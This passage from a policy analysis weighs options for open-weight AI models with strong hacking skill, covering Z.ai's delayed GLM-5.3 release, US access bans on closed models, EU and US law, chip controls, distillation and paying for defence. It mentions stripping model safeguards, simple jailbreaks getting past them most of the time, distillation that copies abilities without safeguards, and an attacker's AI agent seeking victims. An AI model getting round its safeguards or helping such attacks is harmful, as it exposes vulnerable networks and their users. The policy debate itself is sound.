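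Critics reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Reviewers can account for this by removing the refusals themselves, adding some training in hacking and testing the resulting model. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can get round closed models' safeguards too, for example by training another model on their outputs. That takes much more work, so the comparison isn't very convincing.

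### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can use the time to strengthen safeguards, warn the makers of vulnerable software or change its mind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 roughly two weeks before publishing its weights. During that time, security partners chosen by Z.ai tested the model in controlled settings.

There is little public evidence that the delay achieved much. Axios reports that Z.ai's list of more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, went online on the day of the announcement. The two weeks of testing therefore can't have produced it. Z.ai's model card contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no findings from the partners. In the tests that Anthropic published in September, simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards at least 64% of the time.

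The delay was also incomplete. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back the full model. The article also lists subscriptions and prices for using GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service, but *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted WIRED article, describes a release limited to trusted partners, so it is unclear how many people could already use the model.

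Still, the delay gave the public some warning. OpenAI's Greg Brockman used the delay to urge organisations to scan their systems with AI before attackers did, though OpenAI would benefit commercially if they used its models. Z.ai also set a precedent by openly treating hacking skill as a reason to delay release.

Delaying a release until most users had installed fixes would take several months, and competition makes that unlikely. If Z.ai had waited until October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have published a model that a rival had already overtaken. Z.ai's model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a single month. Many of those are probably automated or repeated, but Z.ai can't recall any of the copies.

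### Limits on who may use closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose for themselves who could use their best hacking models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department had required an export licence for access by any foreigner, even though the models stayed on Anthropic's servers.

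The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the concern was a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic says other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a product to defend, but it also repeated in the statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

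By July the Trump administration was choosing which companies could use new closed models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Martin writes that in December Anthropic banned the use of Claude to break encryption, after reports that the NSA had pressed AI companies to curb such work.

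The June order could keep Mythos 5's abilities from foreign attackers only until someone released the weights of a comparable model, which Moonshot did in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The order therefore delayed those attackers by about five months at most. Since then, strict limits on Mythos 5 have mainly affected people who obey rules. The limits may also help some criminals hide by pushing them from monitored closed models to private copies of open ones.

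Limits on newer models are still useful because GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into Zero Energy in AISI's published tests, which no open-weight model has done. It would make sense to restrict the newest models most and relax the limits on older ones as open models catch up. Nationality is a poor basis for such limits, because a rule based on it lets an American criminal use a model that a British hospital's security team can't.

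### Laws on publishing weights

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of openly licensed models from some paperwork, unless the models pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of these models.

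The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active parameter for every token of training text. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³

Without full figures from Z.ai, outsiders can't be sure which side of the computing-power threshold GLM-5.3 is on. Computing power is also a poor guide to hacking skill, since GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits than GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. The European Commission can instead designate a model because of its abilities, which seems to fit GLM-5.3 better.

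The Commission can also fine developers and demand that they withdraw a model. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with little business in Europe, and withdrawing a model does not remove the copies people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, concluded that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

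The United States has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, and makes sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
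2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. None of the signatories is Chinese. The first layer also calls for monitoring after release, which a developer can't do on someone else's private copy. For open-weight models, the accord can therefore help mainly before release.

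Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for purposes such as security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon exclude models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot, as well as models substantially derived from theirs. Neither was law by mid-October. These bills might protect agencies from hidden defects or dependence on a rival, but they would not stop criminals from using the models.

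Some proposals are broader. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", and Lawfare also describes efforts to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety review and to enforce the ban through American cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face. He compares the ban to gun control, which can reduce harm even though some criminals still get guns.

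A ban of this kind would keep a dangerous model away from most businesses and casual users but would be much less effective against a determined attacker. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up 753 gigabytes, which a person with a gigabit connection could copy from another user in under two hours. Running the model takes data-centre chips, so cloud companies are the better place to enforce a ban. But those companies would have to find out what customers run on rented machines, and attackers could rent machines in countries where American law doesn't apply.

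Unlike the United States, China could stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing model weights, but its 2023 rules on generative AI do not generally forbid publication. Those rules apply to services offered to the public in China and deal largely with content and registration.

China has a reason to want limits, because its own networks are vulnerable too. For example, the hacker knaithe's AI agent looked for victims there. MacCarthy hoped that talks between the two countries, due to begin in September, would lead to cooperation on a few narrow dangers such as cyberattacks. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if it required every model sold there to pass the same review. But China also gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models, so its government may prefer to leave the developers alone.

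### Chips and copied answers

Washington can also try to slow Chinese developers while they are still training their models. Its main tool is export controls on advanced chips, but it's hard to tell how much they have contributed to the lag. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If that is true, the controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot. Z.ai has said it trained some models on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so it has a partial substitute for the restricted chips.

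Chip controls probably delay new base models more than further training of existing ones, which usually takes less computing power. GLM-5.3's jump in exploit building came entirely from such training. Once weights are public, export controls on China don't stop a criminal elsewhere from renting chips to run them.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

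Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. At a congressional hearing in June, Meserole (2026) warned in *The AI Security Landscape* that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once the copy's developer publishes the weights. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies also lose customers when others copy their models.

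Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores implied, since Moonshot may have copied mostly answers on other subjects. Fable's safeguards would then have limited what a copy could learn about hacking. But Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3, and was offline for part of that time, so distilling it can hardly account for most of Kimi K3's ability.

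Zhou describes the defences against distillation that Anthropic introduced in October. Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which can be used to extract the model's reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk copying. It says these measures cut how much reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, up to 100,000 of every 100 million users could be wrongly flagged.

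It is too early to say whether this will lengthen the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came out in October, so Moonshot had probably finished most of its training by then. Anthropic wants other providers to adopt similar defences, because otherwise copiers can switch to a less protected model. Even perfect defences wouldn't stop a developer from improving a model through practice on hacking tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

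### Paying for defence

Fixing software helps against every model, whoever published it and however many copies exist. Uren wants governments to concentrate on this, and most other participants in the debate support it too. The June executive order also contains several measures for defence:

- The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA set up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches.
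- CISA issues binding instructions for protecting civilian government systems.
- CISA also helps agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate.
- The government expands a hiring programme for security specialists.

The White House launched the clearinghouse in July. It could stop several companies from sending volunteer maintainers the same report, and its checks could filter out false alarms. But the order provides no new money. It directs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for people who develop AI tools that find flaws, but maintainers mostly need help fixing flaws.

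Such help might be fairly cheap. Each week, Anthropic reports about 150 flaws to open-source maintainers, who release about 23 fixes. If each of the other 127 took a paid engineer two days, including tests and discussion with the maintainers, about 51 full-time engineers could keep up. At $200,000 each, they would cost roughly $10 million a year. The two days and the salary are invented, and the true cost could be higher because engineers work more slowly on unfamiliar projects and other companies also send reports. But a government could easily afford even ten times as much.

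Helping the organisations that have to install the fixes would cost far more. Meserole points to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences and often weren't worth a skilled attacker's time. If models do most of the work of an attack, these operators could become worthwhile targets. A town's waterworks may need new equipment and someone to maintain it, which costs much more than a patch.

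### The case against restriction

The most common objection to restricting open models is that it concentrates power. If nobody may publish a capable model, a few companies decide who gets the technology, and a government can pressure those companies. The June order showed how quickly a government can cut off access, since Anthropic's customers lost two models within hours of a letter that gave no details. Anthropic's proposed legal process would reduce the risk of arbitrary decisions but still leave control with the state and a handful of developers.

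Restrictions also take tools away from safety researchers and from defenders who want to keep their code and unpatched flaws private. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely, and that they should drop export controls that miss their aims and do serious damage.

Supporters of restriction can reply that they only want to hold back models that are good at hacking. Most open-weight models would stay available, including older ones that defenders already use. But hacking and programming skill improve together. Even after Moonshot's filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the flaws in the company's test. A limit on hacking skill could therefore become a limit on publishing any first-rate programming model.

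Restricting open-weight models in one country also makes users more dependent on models from another. Most universities, start-ups and governments can't build a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely on closed ones. Just Security, a site about national security law, argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, these users would turn to Chinese models and China's progress probably wouldn't slow. This is a strong objection to limits on American developers alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that also binds China.

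Bans on buying Chinese models increase demand for American ones, because agencies and contractors that want open weights would need an American supplier. Zhou reports that one start-up, Reflection AI, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October, and that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company. More American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't reduce misuse, because criminals would have more models to choose from if the American ones were as good at hacking as the Chinese ones.

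### Which view supports which option

In the table, Lambert and Saxe represent the view that the industry can survive the danger. Where they, Anthropic, the Commerce Department or Uren have not taken a position, the table shows the position their view implies.

| Option | Anthropic | Lambert and Saxe | Commerce Department | Uren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | yes, with a power to block | yes, as a warning | yes, to measure the lead | yes, as a warning |
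| Delayed release | yes, if long enough to patch | useful but not essential | little effect on the lead | only to gain time |
| Limits on closed models | yes, for the strongest | no, wide access with monitoring | yes | no |
| Limits on publishing weights | yes, for dangerous models | no | perhaps, for Chinese models | no |
| Limits on chips and distillation | yes | of limited use | yes | of limited use |
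| Paying for defence | yes | yes | yes | yes, above all |

All four views support defence, for different reasons. Anthropic wants flaws fixed before an irreversible release, and Lambert expects the industry to need expensive changes anyway. A lead is more useful to the Commerce Department if American defenders use the better models in time. Uren thinks defence is the only remaining option that works. All four views justify paying engineers to fix known flaws without first settling how long the lag is.

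Testing has wide support because each side expects to use the results, though in different ways. If a test showed that an unreleased American model could break into well-defended networks, Anthropic would want the government to be able to stop its release, while Uren would tell network owners to secure their systems faster.

The biggest disagreement is over limits on access to closed models. Anthropic and the Commerce Department both favour such limits, but the June order showed that they can disagree about who should set the limits and on what evidence. Saxe would rather give defenders wide access and watch for abuse, and Uren doubts that a provider can tell a criminal from a hired tester. The case for limits is stronger the longer open models take to catch up. With a lag of four to seven months, a limit has to apply from the day a closed model is released, and defenders have to be given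 access.
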